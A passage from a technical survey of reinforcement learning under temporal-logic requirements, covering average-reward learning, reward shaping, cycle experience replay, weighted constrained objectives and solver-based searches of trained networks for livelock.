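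The paper reports no experiments. When it appeared, average-reward algorithms had been proved to converge only in restricted environments, and a reward machine with a sink state violates the usual restrictions. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) proposes methods for general finite environments. The methods need to know only the transition graph, which the small reward machine requires anyway. In *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options*, Saha, Deb and colleagues (2026) prove the first convergence rates for Q-learning with average rewards and reward machines. The mean squared error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of iterations. A user still cannot tell from this rate when to stop learning in an unknown environment, because average rewards are no more PAC-learnable than LTL.

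### Learning in a single run

The sink state also prevents learning in one uninterrupted run. Once the robot knows all the transitions, a single deviation ends its rewards until someone restarts both the robot and the machine. Kazemi and colleagues presented a method without restarts at a conference in 2022 and extended it in a journal article in March 2026.

They assume that the environment is communicating, meaning that some policy can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the requirement is an absolute liveness property: if a run satisfies it, so does the same run with any finite sequence added to the front. In LTL, this means that the formula φ is satisfiable and equivalent to F φ. F goal, GF a, FG a and GF a ∧ GF b all qualify.

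Responsiveness, G(request → F answer), does not meet this condition, because a run without requests satisfies it but the same run with one unanswered request added at the start does not. The weaker formula FG(request → F answer) meets the condition. The two formulas differ only on runs in which the requests eventually stop and the last ones go unanswered, so they are equivalent for a system with endless requests.

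Under both assumptions the best satisfaction probability is either 0 or 1, so a learner gains nothing by taking risks. But the product of the environment and the automaton may not be communicating even if the environment is. The automaton for (FG a) ∨ (FG ¬a), for example, must commit to one of the two options and cannot go back. Kazemi and colleagues add a reset action, which returns the automaton to its initial state, leaves the robot where it is and earns a negative reward c. From anywhere in the product, the robot can go to the environment's initial state, reset the automaton and reach every other state from there. Finitely many resets do no harm, because only a finite prefix of the run comes before the last one.

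A policy that resets the automaton infinitely often can earn a high average reward while violating the requirement. Suppose the requirement is FG a ∧ GF g, and the robot can choose between two loops. On the slow loop, a always holds and g holds once every 20 steps. The fast loop has ten steps, nine with both a and g and one with neither, so it violates FG a. If the robot takes the fast loop and resets the automaton just before the bad step, it collects nine rewards of 1 and one reset reward of c every 11 steps, for an average of (9 + c)/11. With c = −1 this is 0.73, compared with 0.05 on the slow loop. The slow loop has the higher average only if c is below −8.45.

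Kazemi and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty always works for policies that are memoryless on the product. The required size depends on how rarely such a policy can reset, which the learner does not know, so the penalty c has the same weakness as the discount factor γ. In their experiments, they tuned c by hand, and it ranged from −1 to −150. No penalty is large enough for policies with unlimited memory, because a robot that resets more and more rarely has a long-run average penalty of zero.

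### What the average does to idling

The learning algorithm, Differential Q-learning, keeps an estimate r̄ of the best average reward along with the Q-values. After an action with reward r, it moves the action's Q-value towards r − r̄ + (the highest Q-value in the next state). The update therefore subtracts r̄ at every step, whatever the robot does.

This breaks the tie between acting and idling. In the one-state example with an accepting loop and an idle loop, the best average is 1, so the Q-value of idling is 1 lower than that of accepting. With the two discount factors γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, the difference was 0.00001. For the two stations, the best average is 1/4, so the Q-value of serving a station that is not due is 1/4 lower than that of serving the one that is. A livelock also cannot keep a falsely high value, because once r̄ is positive, each update inside the loop lowers the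 values there until leaving has a higher value than staying.

The method's equation never has a unique solution, because adding the same number to all Q-values leaves it satisfied (*O(1/n) Convergence Rate for RVI Q-Learning*). Without a discount factor, the updates also don't shrink errors in the way that proofs for discounted rewards rely on. The convergence proof requires, among other things, a communicating product and a learner that updates every state-action pair infinitely often.

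Kazemi and colleagues compared their average-reward method with the random ending of Hahn and colleagues and the two discount factors of Bozkurt and colleagues. They first trained all three in single runs without restarts, using 200 random parameter settings per method and task and 10 million steps per setting. On many tasks, none of the settings for the two older methods worked. The average-reward method always had some settings that reached a satisfaction probability of 1. This test favoured the average-reward method because the older methods assume restarts.

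In a second test, the older methods could restart, and the researchers tuned all parameters by hand. The table gives training times in seconds for four of the ten tasks.

| Task | Product states | Average reward, no restarts | Random ending | Two discount factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| adverse | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
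| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

Across the ten tasks, the average-reward method was the fastest on three and the slowest on three, including the two with the largest products. It is therefore not faster in general, but it is a good choice when nobody can restart the system.

### A second objective below the requirement

The journal article also lets a designer add an ordinary reward to rank only the policies with the highest satisfaction probability. Suppose a robot must visit a cell labelled a infinitely often and earns 1 for each step in which it stays in another cell. If it stays for k steps between visits, its average reward is k/(k + 2), which is 0.98 for k = 98. A robot that stays longer each time reaches an average of 1 and still satisfies GF a, so it ranks best. In the two-station example, if the second objective is a reward of 1 per service, the best robot is the one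 that lets the waits at B double forever.

To get a policy with finite memory, Kazemi and colleagues add one bit to the reward machine. While the bit is 0, the robot collects the ordinary reward, and at each step the bit switches to 1 with probability β. While it is 1, the machine subtracts a penalty from every step's reward until the robot takes an accepting transition, which resets the bit to 0. For small enough β and suitable penalties, the learned policy satisfies the requirement with the highest possible probability and comes within ε of the best ordinary reward. Shrinking β towards 0 over time removes the ε, but it also lets the waits between accepting transitions grow without limit. A fixed β is better when waiting times matter, because the bit then stays at 0 for an average of 1/β steps before switching to 1.

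In seven case studies, the learned policies satisfied the requirement with probability 1. Their average reward was within 0.004 of the optimum in six cases and 0.1 below it in the seventh.

A designer can also set a minimum probability for one recurring goal and maximise the probability of another. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025) give the example of a robot that services several locations and must keep returning to its charger with at least a given probability. They show that even choosing at random among deterministic memoryless policies at the start may not be enough, because each one can starve one of the goals. Adding one bit of memory to record which goal the robot visited last solves this problem.

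### Why a closed loop can look as good as the goal

Palasamudram and colleagues use no rewards. They treat every requirement as a problem of reaching a goal and, like Ashok and colleagues, keep upper and lower bounds on the probability of success. The learner explores mostly by taking the actions with the highest upper bound U, but this optimism causes problems in closed loops.

Suppose the robot's only action at the start leads to the goal with probability 1/2 and otherwise to state s₁. From s₁ the robot can only go to s₂, and from s₂ only back to s₁. U is initially 1 everywhere, and each update sets U(s₁) to U(s₂) and U(s₂) to U(s₁), so both stay at 1. The upper bound at the start therefore stays at 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, although the true value is 1/2. More data cannot help, because the transition probabilities inside the loop are already correct.

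To correct the bound, the algorithm collapses the loop into a single state. It replaces moves within the loop with actions that lead nowhere, whose value is 1 if the loop contains the goal and 0 otherwise. Actions that leave the loop keep their probabilities. The collapsed state takes the value of the best exit. This loop has no exit, so the collapsed state's value is 0 and the bound for the start falls to 1/2. If the best action is an exit from s₂, the learned policy goes to s₂ and takes it.

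As before, the number of tries needed to rule out a hidden exit depends on the smallest transition probability, p_min. Since p_min is unknown here, the algorithm works in stages and assumes a smaller value in each. In stage k, the assumed p_min, the tolerance ε and the failure probability δ are all 1/2ᵏ. After running each stage's simulations and collapsing the loops, the algorithm recomputes all the bounds from scratch so that errors from earlier stages do not carry over.

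Eventually the guess for p_min is low enough, and the tolerance falls below the gap between the best and second-best satisfaction probabilities. From then on, every successful stage returns an optimal policy. The failure probabilities add up to 1, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages return a suboptimal policy.

In the two-route example, the smallest probability and the gap are both 0.1, so the guarantee begins at stage 4. It would still begin there if the long route took 200 steps, while the discount-based method would need many more rounds. The 2024 theorem already guarantees optimal policies from some round on, although Palasamudram and colleagues describe it as guaranteeing only that the policies' values converge. They contribute an expression for the threshold in terms of the environment's probabilities, and they test the method.

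But by their formula, stage 4 of the two-route example requires more than 10⁵⁴ samples of each transition. The implementation uses far fewer samples, a number that grows with the square of k, so the proven guarantee does not cover it. The proven lower bound on the gap between policies is also tiny, about 6 × 10⁻²⁴ for four states, two actions and probabilities that are multiples of 0.1. The tolerance does not fall below that bound until stage 78.

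The results on nine standard benchmarks are much better than these bounds suggest. The success probability of the learned policy settled at stage 2 in the median case and at stage 7 in the worst case. It ended within 0.01 of the optimum on every benchmark, although on one of them the optimum was 0, which every policy achieves. On a version of the dining philosophers with 956 states, the learner had an optimal policy after about 35,000 samples, when it had seen fewer than half of the states. Its bounds began to close only around stage 16, so for about 14 stages it had an optimal policy but no evidence that the policy was optimal.

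Even when the bounds meet, they are not evidence of the true value if the guess for p_min is too high. In the mirror-image environments used for the impossibility proof, one action leads to the goal with probability 10⁻⁸ at each step. At stage 10, the learner assumes that no transition has a probability below about 0.001. After about 10,000 tries of each action without reaching the goal, it concludes that the loop has no exit and sets both bounds to 0, although the best policy succeeds with certainty. The guess is low enough only from stage 27. The implementation stops when the gap between the bounds no longer shrinks enough, so it could stop long before stage 27 and report that the task is impossible.

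### Counting mistakes instead

Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, offer a rule for stopping. Their algorithm learns in episodes, each with its own policy. The regret after K episodes is the sum of the gaps between the best satisfaction probability and each policy's satisfaction probability. They prove that, with high probability, the regret grows no faster than the square root of K, apart from logarithmic factors. The average gap therefore goes to 0, and the user can stop once the proven bound on it is small enough.

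The algorithm needs to know p_min, which Palasamudram and colleagues only guess. Like theirs, it also needs a way to return the robot to its initial state. It first uses p_min to learn the transition graph, then finds the end components and sorts them into accepting and non-accepting ones. This deals with closed loops in advance, because the optimistic learner avoids the non-accepting components. In each episode, the learner follows the policy that would be best in the most favourable environment consistent with the data. The episode ends at the goal or at a deadline, which the algorithm recalculates for each episode.

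The test for accepting components is too strict for some requirements because it rejects any maximal component containing a state that the automaton may visit only finitely often. For FG a, it rejects a room where the robot could stay forever in a cell with a, because the robot could also step into a cell without a. The test is correct for GF a and similar requirements, whose automata have no such states.

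In the experiments, the learner had to reach a target on a grid without hitting a wall, and it knew the transition graph in advance. On a 6 × 6 grid, where moves failed with probability 0.1, the average regret fell within the first few episodes. On a 4 × 4 grid, the algorithm converged faster than the PAC algorithm of Perez and colleagues, which updates its policy only after collecting enough samples. The proven limit on episode length is again far more pessimistic, exceeding 10³⁵ steps for the 17 states of the larger grid and a p_min of 0.01.

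Palasamudram and colleagues object that a regret-free learner may return bad policies infinitely often. A learner that fails completely in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16, ... and is optimal in all others has a regret of about √K after K episodes. Stopping it at an arbitrary episode therefore carries a small but nonzero risk of getting a bad policy. Their own learner makes only finitely many mistakes, but a user can't tell whether the last one has already happened. If p_min is known, the regret bound is more useful to a designer who has to deploy a policy on a given day. If p_min is unknown, none of these methods can certify the policy deployed that day.

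Wagner and colleagues calculated how much this knowledge helps a learner that can try any action in any state. Up to logarithmic factors, learning to visit a target infinitely often takes about 1/p + B/ε² tries per state-action pair, where p is a lower bound on certain transition probabilities and B bounds the average time until runs settle. Learning to reach a goal once takes only B/ε². They prove that no algorithm can avoid the extra 1/p tries, which are needed to identify the end components. With B = 100 and ε = 0.05, B/ε² is 40,000, while 1/p is 1,000 if p = 0.001 and 100 million if p = 10⁻⁸.

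Kazemi and colleagues used a model checker to confirm that their tuned runs had produced optimal policies, and the model checker had all the transition probabilities that the learner lacked.

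## Temporal-logic rewards and constraints for neural-network policies, 2021 to 2026

Kazemi and colleagues could confirm their policies with a model checker because their environments had finitely many states. A robot arm or a car has continuous positions and speeds, so a learner cannot keep a table with one value per state. Instead it trains a neural network that takes the state as a list of numbers and outputs Q-values or an action. The automaton still runs alongside the environment, and its state is an extra input to the network.

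In such environments, an untrained policy rarely reaches an accepting transition. Suppose a robot must keep visiting four regions, and moving at random gives it a one-in-20 chance of completing each leg of the round before the training episode ends. It completes a round in about one of every 160,000 episodes and receives no reward until it first does so.

Training also has to cut runs into episodes, which last between 120 and 1,000 steps in the experiments described here. If a round takes longer than an episode, even a perfect policy earns no reward. If a policy completes two rounds per episode but would then circle forever without finishing another, its training data look the same as those of a policy that would keep completing rounds. The learner also cannot detect livelock by looking for repeated states, since continuous states may never repeat exactly.

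In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) interpret formulas over finite runs because episodes are finite. Their rewards cover reaching goals and staying safe. Other researchers have kept the infinite-run meaning of the formula and tried to make the rewards more frequent.

### Rewards for getting closer

Reward shaping, the usual remedy for rare rewards, adds small rewards for progress, but it can create a livelock of its own. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted a learner to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The bicycle circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because each lap earned rewards on the stretch towards the goal without being penalised on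 the way back.

Klassen's (2016) university lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* gives a numerical example of a bicycle that is rewarded for moving towards a goal. Each move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. With a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, one step forward and one step back give a total reward of (−1 + 3) + (−1) = 1. The bicycle can repeat these two steps forever, so it eventually earns more than it would by reaching the goal.

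Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved which shaping rewards avoid this. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), which is a number, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an infinite run, this changes the discounted return by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, because the potential of every later state is added once and subtracted once under the same discount. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the optimal policies stay the same. They also proved that for any shaping reward of a different form, there is some environment in which it makes a wrong policy optimal.

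In the lecture's example, successive positions on the way to the goal have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns the bonus of 3, but a step back now incurs an additional penalty of 3. The total reward for the lap is −2, the same as without shaping.

The factor γ in the formula makes the rewards for stepping forward and back cancel. With γ = 0.99 and potentials 0 and 3, the step forward adds 2.97. The step back subtracts 3 one step later, which discounts to 2.97. If a designer leaves out γ and uses the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the first lap adds 3 − 2.97 = 0.03 to the return. That is too little to offset the move penalties in the lecture's example, but if moves have no penalty, circling increases the return again.

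Potentials can also depend on an automaton's state. For the two stations, let the potential be 1/2 while B is due and 0 while A is due, with no discounting within a round. Serving A then earns 1/2 immediately, and completing the round earns the usual 1 minus 1/2. The total reward for a round is still 1, but the learner receives half of it earlier.

Cutting off episodes breaks the cancellation. If an episode stops while B is due, the robot keeps the 1/2 it would later have lost, so it gains reward in every episode by serving A and never B. Setting the potential to 0 at the last step of each episode removes this gain. No potential can repair an unsuitable reward, because the theorem preserves whatever was optimal before. If the original reward makes a gamble better than the safe route, the shaped reward does too.

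### An error bound for any class of policies

Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, start from a reward of 1 in each accepting state and apply the discount factor γ only there, which they call eventual discounting. This is essentially the rule that Hahn and colleagues reached in 2020. With either rule, a network can settle on a false value for a livelock. The paper adds an error bound that also covers infinite classes of policies, such as networks with continuous weights.

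Let P be a policy's satisfaction probability, V its expected return and O the average number of accepting visits in its failing runs. Then

P ≤ (1 − γ)V ≤ P + log(1/γ) · O.

The policy with the best return therefore falls short of the best satisfaction probability by at most 2 log(1/γ) times the largest O of any policy. With γ = 0.99, the shortfall is at most 0.10 if no policy averages more than 5 accepting visits in its failing runs. If some policy averages 50, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless.

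The largest O is finite if there are finitely many policies, but with infinitely many there may be no largest O. Suppose a delivery robot passes a staircase on every lap and falls with probability θ per lap, where θ depends on a network weight that sets its distance from the edge. For every θ above 0 the robot eventually falls, so its satisfaction probability is 0. But with γ = 0.99 and θ = 0.0001, (1 − γ)V is 0.99, because the robot completes about 10,000 laps on average before it falls.

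Voloshin and colleagues call this a good-looking bad policy and suspect that the problem is unavoidable without strong assumptions about the environment. They point out that computers store numbers with finite precision, so in practice the number of policies is finite and so is the largest O, though it may be extremely large. They also suggest requiring the right behaviour only for a long but finite time. That may be all the delivery robot's owner wants, since the robot may wear out before completing 10,000 laps.

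### Replaying a step with another station due

Eventual discounting leaves rewards as rare as before, so Voloshin and colleagues generate extra experience from the automaton, which the designer knows in full. The robot's surroundings react to its actions in the same way whatever state the automaton is in. After each real step, the learner can therefore compute what the automaton would have done from each of its other states and store those imagined steps along with the real one.

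Suppose the two-station robot serves B while A is due, which achieves nothing. The method also stores a copy of that step with B due, in which serving B completes a round and earns 1. The learner can then find out, before it has completed a round, that serving B is valuable when B is due. For limit-deterministic automata, the method also stores every possible jump.

Q-learning can use these steps one at a time, but policy-gradient methods, which make actions more likely if a high return followed them, need whole episodes. So for policy gradients, the method replays the episode from every possible starting state of the automaton and adds a copy for each moment at which a jump was possible. When actions are continuous, the network first decides at random, with a learned probability, whether to jump, and chooses a movement only if it does not.

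The tests included two liveness formulas in Flatworld, a flat area with coloured regions and continuous positions. FG yellow requires the robot to reach the yellow region and stay there. GF(yellow ∧ XF red) ∧ G ¬blue requires it to keep going back and forth between yellow and red without ever entering blue. The liveness part is equivalent to GF yellow ∧ GF red, so the full formula is the two-station requirement with a forbidden region added. In a driving simulator, a car had to pass two points on a circular track infinitely often without crashing.

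Replay clearly sped up learning everywhere except in the driving simulator. It is less clear whether the policies satisfied the formulas, because Voloshin and colleagues judged this by eye from a plotted run of the final policy in nearly every environment. They say that computing the probability that such a policy satisfies its formula is an open problem outside finite environments.

### Partial credit for a round

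With replay, the learner still earns nothing for a single leg of a round unless that leg ends in an accepting state from some starting state of the automaton. Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2025), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, give credit for the legs themselves. Their method, CyclER, works as follows:

1. Before training, a graph search lists every way to get from the automaton's initial state to an accepting state, and from one accepting state to the next, without unnecessary detours.
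2. After an episode, the method splits the run at its accepting visits and compares each piece with every route on the list. A route with n transitions gives 1/n for each of them that the piece contains.
3. The piece gets the rewards of the route that gives the highest total.

Suppose a robot must keep visiting red, green and yellow, and an episode ends after it has visited red and then green. The route "red, green, yellow" gives 1/3 for each of the two visits, or 2/3 in all. The route "red, then yellow and green at once" gives 1/2, so CyclER uses the first route. Without shaping, the reward would have been 0.

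These rewards are not differences of potentials, so the 1999 theorem does not rule out rewarding an agent for going in circles. In some automata, a run can lose progress and make it again. A robot that has to carry parcels from A to B could pick one up, drop it and pick it up again, collecting credit for each pickup. With no discount between accepting visits, its return would be infinite, although it never delivers anything. CyclER prevents this by recording which transitions the run has taken since the last accepting visit and rewarding each of them only once. The network receives this record as an input. A failing run can then collect at most the credit for one more round after its last accepting visit, and Shah and colleagues use this to prove an error bound like that for eventual discounting. The proof assumes a limit on the number of accepting visits in failing runs, an assumption that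 the staircase example violates.

In continuous environments, even the next region can be hard to find, so CyclER can use a distance measure to reward each step by how much closer it brings the robot to the next region on the route. As written, this reward is negative when the robot retreats, so going back and forth adds up to zero. If only advances were rewarded, the robot could keep collecting reward without ever reaching the region, like the circling bicycle.

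An older approach scores the entire run by how nearly it satisfies the formula, taking the maximum over time for F and the minimum for G. Shah and colleagues object that this score does not distinguish completing a task once from completing it three times. It can also favour a run that visits none of the required regions and slightly enters the forbidden one over a run that visits two of the three and stays out. Deadlines make such scores more meaningful, but they still depend on the whole history. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, instead track deadlines with an automaton that has a clock. If a policy achieves their maximum return of 1, it meets the timed requirement with probability 1. They advise against maximising the average score, because a few runs with very high scores can make up for many violations.

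Shah and colleagues tested CyclER against the unshaped reward with replay in three continuous environments. In Flat World, the robot had to keep visiting three regions and avoid a fourth. In Zones it had to keep visiting four regions, and in Buttons it had to keep pressing two buttons without touching moving obstacles. The environments also offered extra reward unrelated to these tasks, for example for entering small bonus areas. The table shows average accepting visits per run and the extra reward collected, over 50 runs that were longer than the training episodes.

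| Training | Flat World: visits | Flat World: extra reward | Zones: visits | Buttons: visits | Buttons: extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER with extra reward | 2.0 | 45.3 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 30.4 |
| Replay with extra reward | 0.0 | 103.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 118.8 |
| Replay without extra reward | 0.8 | 30.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 13.2 |

Two methods that score runs by how nearly they satisfy the formula had no accepting visits in either Zones or Buttons, so CyclER is much better at finding the accepting states. Shah and colleagues conclude that CyclER's policies can go round the accepting cycle indefinitely, but about two rounds per run is weak evidence for GF. In one of their plots, a policy from the third row scored one accepting visit, then turned back and made no visible progress towards the next region.

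In CyclER, the number of cycles grows with the size of the automaton, from 4 for the three-state automaton in Buttons to 44 for the eight-state one in Zones. For FG x without a distance measure, CyclER gives the same rewards as the unshaped method, because the formula has no intermediate steps to reward.

### Subgoals with a separate safety estimate

In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025), automaton transitions into states from which acceptance is impossible define what the robot must avoid at the current stage. The other transitions define the places it should reach next, which the network receives as subgoals.

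Subgoals allow a standard technique called hindsight experience replay. If the robot aimed for one place and ended up at another, the learner stores the attempt as though the second place had been the goal, so it still learns from the failed attempt how to reach that second place.

Manganaris and colleagues define a safety signal that is negative during a violation and positive otherwise, and a second network predicts the signal's lowest future value. Ordinary constrained methods instead predict the sum of all future costs, which is hard to learn. The policy picks the action with the highest expected reward among those whose predicted minimum is above 0. In a random environment, the predicted minimum is an average over runs, so a positive value doesn't rule out occasional violations.

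In finite environments, the method converges to the policy with the best discounted return under a single γ and a reward of 1 in accepting states. That policy does not necessarily have the highest probability of satisfying the specification, as in the 2018 counterexamples. The safety network blocks actions that may lead to a forbidden state, but not those that may lead to livelock. The method also requires a deterministic Büchi automaton, so it cannot handle FG a.

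The tests used a simulated point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot, with five million training steps and five training runs per task. Four of the five tasks were finite, such as reaching two places in order. The fifth was the liveness task GF(g₁ ∧ XF g₂) ∧ G ¬o, which requires going back and forth between two places forever while avoiding an obstacle. For the finite tasks, success meant satisfying the formula over an episode of 1,000 steps. Manganaris and colleagues write that this criterion makes no sense for the loop task, so they counted an episode as a success if the robot stayed safe and completed at least one loop.

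| Robot | Success on the loop task | Average steps in an accepting state, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 62.5% | 2.2 |
| Quadcopter | 82.5% | 2.4 |
| Four-legged robot | 77.5% | 0.9 |

Two earlier methods scored 0% on this task with all three robots, so the improvement is large, but a robot that completes one loop and then livelocks counts as a success. The second column suggests that most runs contained very few loops, regardless of what the robots would have done after the runs ended. The point mass's success rate also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points.

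Removing hindsight replay cut the average success rate on the other four tasks from 91.5% to 12.9%. Replacing the predicted minimum with the usual sum of costs cut the average from 75.4% to 4.6% on the finite tasks with safety constraints. Manganaris and colleagues transferred a policy from simulation to a real robot arm in a storage cabinet. The arm had to reach three places in order without hitting the wall or the table. This task is finite, so the demonstration did not test recurrence.

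### One network for many formulas

The methods described so far train a new policy for each formula. *DeepLTL* (2024) describes a single policy that can satisfy formulas it was not trained on. The network receives a sequence of conditions that would lead the formula's automaton to acceptance, for example "reach red while avoiding blue, then reach green". Many formulas break down into such steps, so a policy that has learned the steps can combine them in new ways.

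Much of the testing used finite tasks, such as reaching three randomly chosen places in order or reaching some places while avoiding others. Policies were measured by success rate and average number of steps to completion, both of which can be determined within an episode. The specifications also covered recurrence (GF) and persistence (FG), and the experiments treated formulas over infinite runs separately. Steps to completion is undefined for GF a, because a run never finishes satisfying it. A good score on finite tasks is therefore not enough evidence that a policy meets a liveness requirement, since the policy can perform well on every leg and still stall between rounds.

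### A reward subject to the formula

Designers often have other objectives besides the formula. For example, a robot should serve both stations forever and also use little energy or do as much work as possible. The designer then wants the policy that earns the most extra reward among those most likely to satisfy the formula. Two common ways to solve this constrained problem are to rank the objectives, with the formula first, and to add them together, with a large weight on the formula.

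Ranking a safety requirement above reward is straightforward. At each step, the policy of Manganaris and colleagues discards the unsafe actions and chooses the most rewarding of the rest. The same method fails for liveness. In the two-station product, all eight state-action pairs have a satisfaction value of 1, so filtering on that value removes none of them. If the extra reward is 1 per service, the robot then picks "serve A" at every step and starves B, although no single action violates the requirement. This is why Kazemi and colleagues needed an extra bit of memory to rank the two objectives.

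Shah and colleagues use a weight. Let R be the discounted extra reward of a policy and V its return under eventual discounting. The learner maximises R + λV. Suppose that every policy without the best V falls short of it by more than some gap ε. They prove that a policy with the best sum also has the best V if

λ > (R_max − R_min) / (ε(1 − γ)),

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest extra rewards for one step. The proof compares the most that a policy could gain with the least that it would lose. Ignoring the formula can raise R by at most (R_max − R_min)/(1 − γ) and lowers λV by more than λε.

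In the two-station example, the discount factor is 0.9 for the extra reward and 0.99 per completed round for V. A robot that serves only A has R = 10 and V = 0, and one that alternates has R = 5.3 and V = 100. With λ = 0.02, their totals R + λV are 10 and 7.3, so maximizing the total starves B. Alternating has the higher total only when λ is above about 0.047.

The calculation assumes infinite runs. If the learner counts only what happens within an episode of 120 steps, the alternating robot completes 30 rounds and its V is about 26. Alternation then scores higher than starvation only if λ is above about 0.18. A λ of 0.15, which meets the condition of the theorem, would produce starvation in training.

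Shah and colleagues varied λ for CyclER in Flat World, where the extra reward comes from the bonus areas:

| λ | Accepting visits per run | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0 | 62.7 |
| 200 | 0.0 | 69.6 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 37.2 |
| 400 | 2.1 | 34.3 |

With the two lower weights, the robot collects nearly twice as much extra reward but never completes a round. A designer who looked only at the extra reward would choose λ = 200, which scores highest but fails the requirement. Above the threshold, the choice of weight seems to matter less. The last two rows differ little, and a weight of 400 gave an extra reward of 45.3 in the main comparison.

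Raising the weight λ does not help if the learner never finds an accepting state, because λV is then 0 for every λ. The unshaped method with replay used a weight of 1,000 in all three environments, the best value found in a search over settings, and still made no accepting visits. Starvation in training can therefore mean that the weight is too low or that the reward is too rare, and a higher weight fixes only the first problem. Shah and colleagues have no systematic way to find λ, since the gap ε is usually unknown. They suggest tuning it by raising it until the policy reaches a desired return for the formula.

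Even a sufficient weight does not limit how long B waits. Suppose the robot has served A and, at each step after that, leaves for B with probability q and otherwise serves A again. For every q above 0, it completes infinitely many rounds with probability 1, and eventual discounting ignores the delays, so V is 100. The extra reward approaches 10 as q approaches 0. A smaller positive q is always better, but at q = 0 the robot starves B, so there is no best policy. With q = 0.0001, B waits 10,000 steps on average, and in most test runs of 1,000 steps this robot would look the same as one that never leaves A.

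## Searching trained networks for loops, 2019 to 2024

Test runs can't distinguish a robot that rarely serves B from one that never does. A policy can also be examined with a solver, because a trained neural network is a fixed formula that a solver can analyze for infinitely many inputs at once. From 2019 on, researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and their collaborators used such solvers to search learned controllers for livelock. The solver needs a model of the environment as well as the network, and the computation grows very quickly with the number of steps.

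### One call to a network

A verification query consists of a network N, a condition P on its input and a condition Q on its output. The solver searches for an input x for which P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold. If it finds one, the query is "satisfiable", and if it proves that none exists, the query is "unsatisfiable". The designer normally chooses Q to be the opposite of the desired behaviour, so any x that the solver finds is a counterexample, and an unsatisfiable query means that the network behaves as desired on every input that satisfies P.

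Suppose a robot serves either A or B at each step, with no travel in between. Let w be the number of steps since it last served B, capped at 10. Its network computes

y = w − 3 − 2 · max(0, w − 4).

If y is positive, the robot serves B and w returns to 0. Otherwise it serves A and w rises by 1. The designer wants the robot to serve B whenever w is at least 4, so P is 4 ≤ w ≤ 10 and Q is y ≤ 0.

max(0, ·) is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common building block of neural networks. A ReLU is either off and outputs 0, or on and outputs its input. The solver can treat the two cases separately, and the formula is linear in each. With the ReLU off, w is at most 4, so P leaves only w = 4, where y is 1. With the ReLU on, y is 5 − w, which is zero or negative for w ≥ 5, so w = 5 is a counterexample. In that state the robot serves A, w rises to 6, y falls further, and B starves. Tests that start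 at w = 0 never reveal this, because the robot always serves B at w = 4.

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ such cases. Solvers rule out most of them in bulk, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) put the limit of the solvers of the time at tens of thousands of neurons per call. Learned controllers for computer systems are often far smaller. Of the 13 they listed, 12 had fixed sizes, between 20 and about 1,500 neurons.

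### A run of many calls

Liveness concerns whole runs, in which each action affects the next input. The designer therefore also has to describe the environment, by giving a set of initial states and a transition relation that specifies which states can follow which. Each state is an input to the network.

An exact transition relation is often too complicated, so the designer may use one that also allows impossible transitions. An unsatisfiable query is still a valid proof, because it covers every real run, but a counterexample may be a run that cannot happen.

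The solver also needs a separate copy of the network for each step. For k steps and n neurons, the worst case grows from 2ⁿ cases to 2ᵏⁿ. With 48 neurons, that is about 3 × 10¹⁴ cases for one step and about 2 × 10⁷² for five. Many controllers receive a record of their last few measurements, so two successive inputs must share all but the oldest and newest entries. Adding this "sliding window" condition to the query shrinks the search.

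### Refuting and proving

Bounded model checking searches for violations of a limited length k. Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, applied it to liveness in learned policies. The designer marks some states as good, meaning that progress happens there, and the solver looks for states x₁, …, xₖ such that:

- x₁ is an initial state;
- each state can follow the one before it;
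- none of the states is good;
- xₖ is the same as an earlier state.

Such a sequence is a lasso without progress, and it is a counterexample to the requirement. If the solver finds none, a longer one may still exist. In the example, a run that starts at w = 5 passes through 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 10 again, so the search finds the lasso with k = 7 but not with k = 6. Eliyahu and colleagues acknowledge that their search also misses every livelock that never repeats a state, whatever k is.

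To prove liveness, k-induction drops the conditions on the first and last states. The solver looks for k successive states, starting anywhere, none of which is good. If no such sequence exists, any k successive states in an infinite run include a good one, so the run visits good states infinitely often.

This query can be satisfiable for every k even if the policy meets the requirement. A robot that starts at w = 0 visits only the states 0 to 4. Its longest stretch without serving B has four states, so k = 5 should be enough for a proof. But the solver may start at w = 10, a state the robot never reaches, where it serves A forever. The designer can exclude such states by adding the invariant w ≤ 4, which holds at the start and is preserved by every step. The query for k = 5 is then unsatisfiable. The invariant may not be realistic, though. If a jammed door can keep the robot from B for one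 step, w reaches 5 and the starvation is real.

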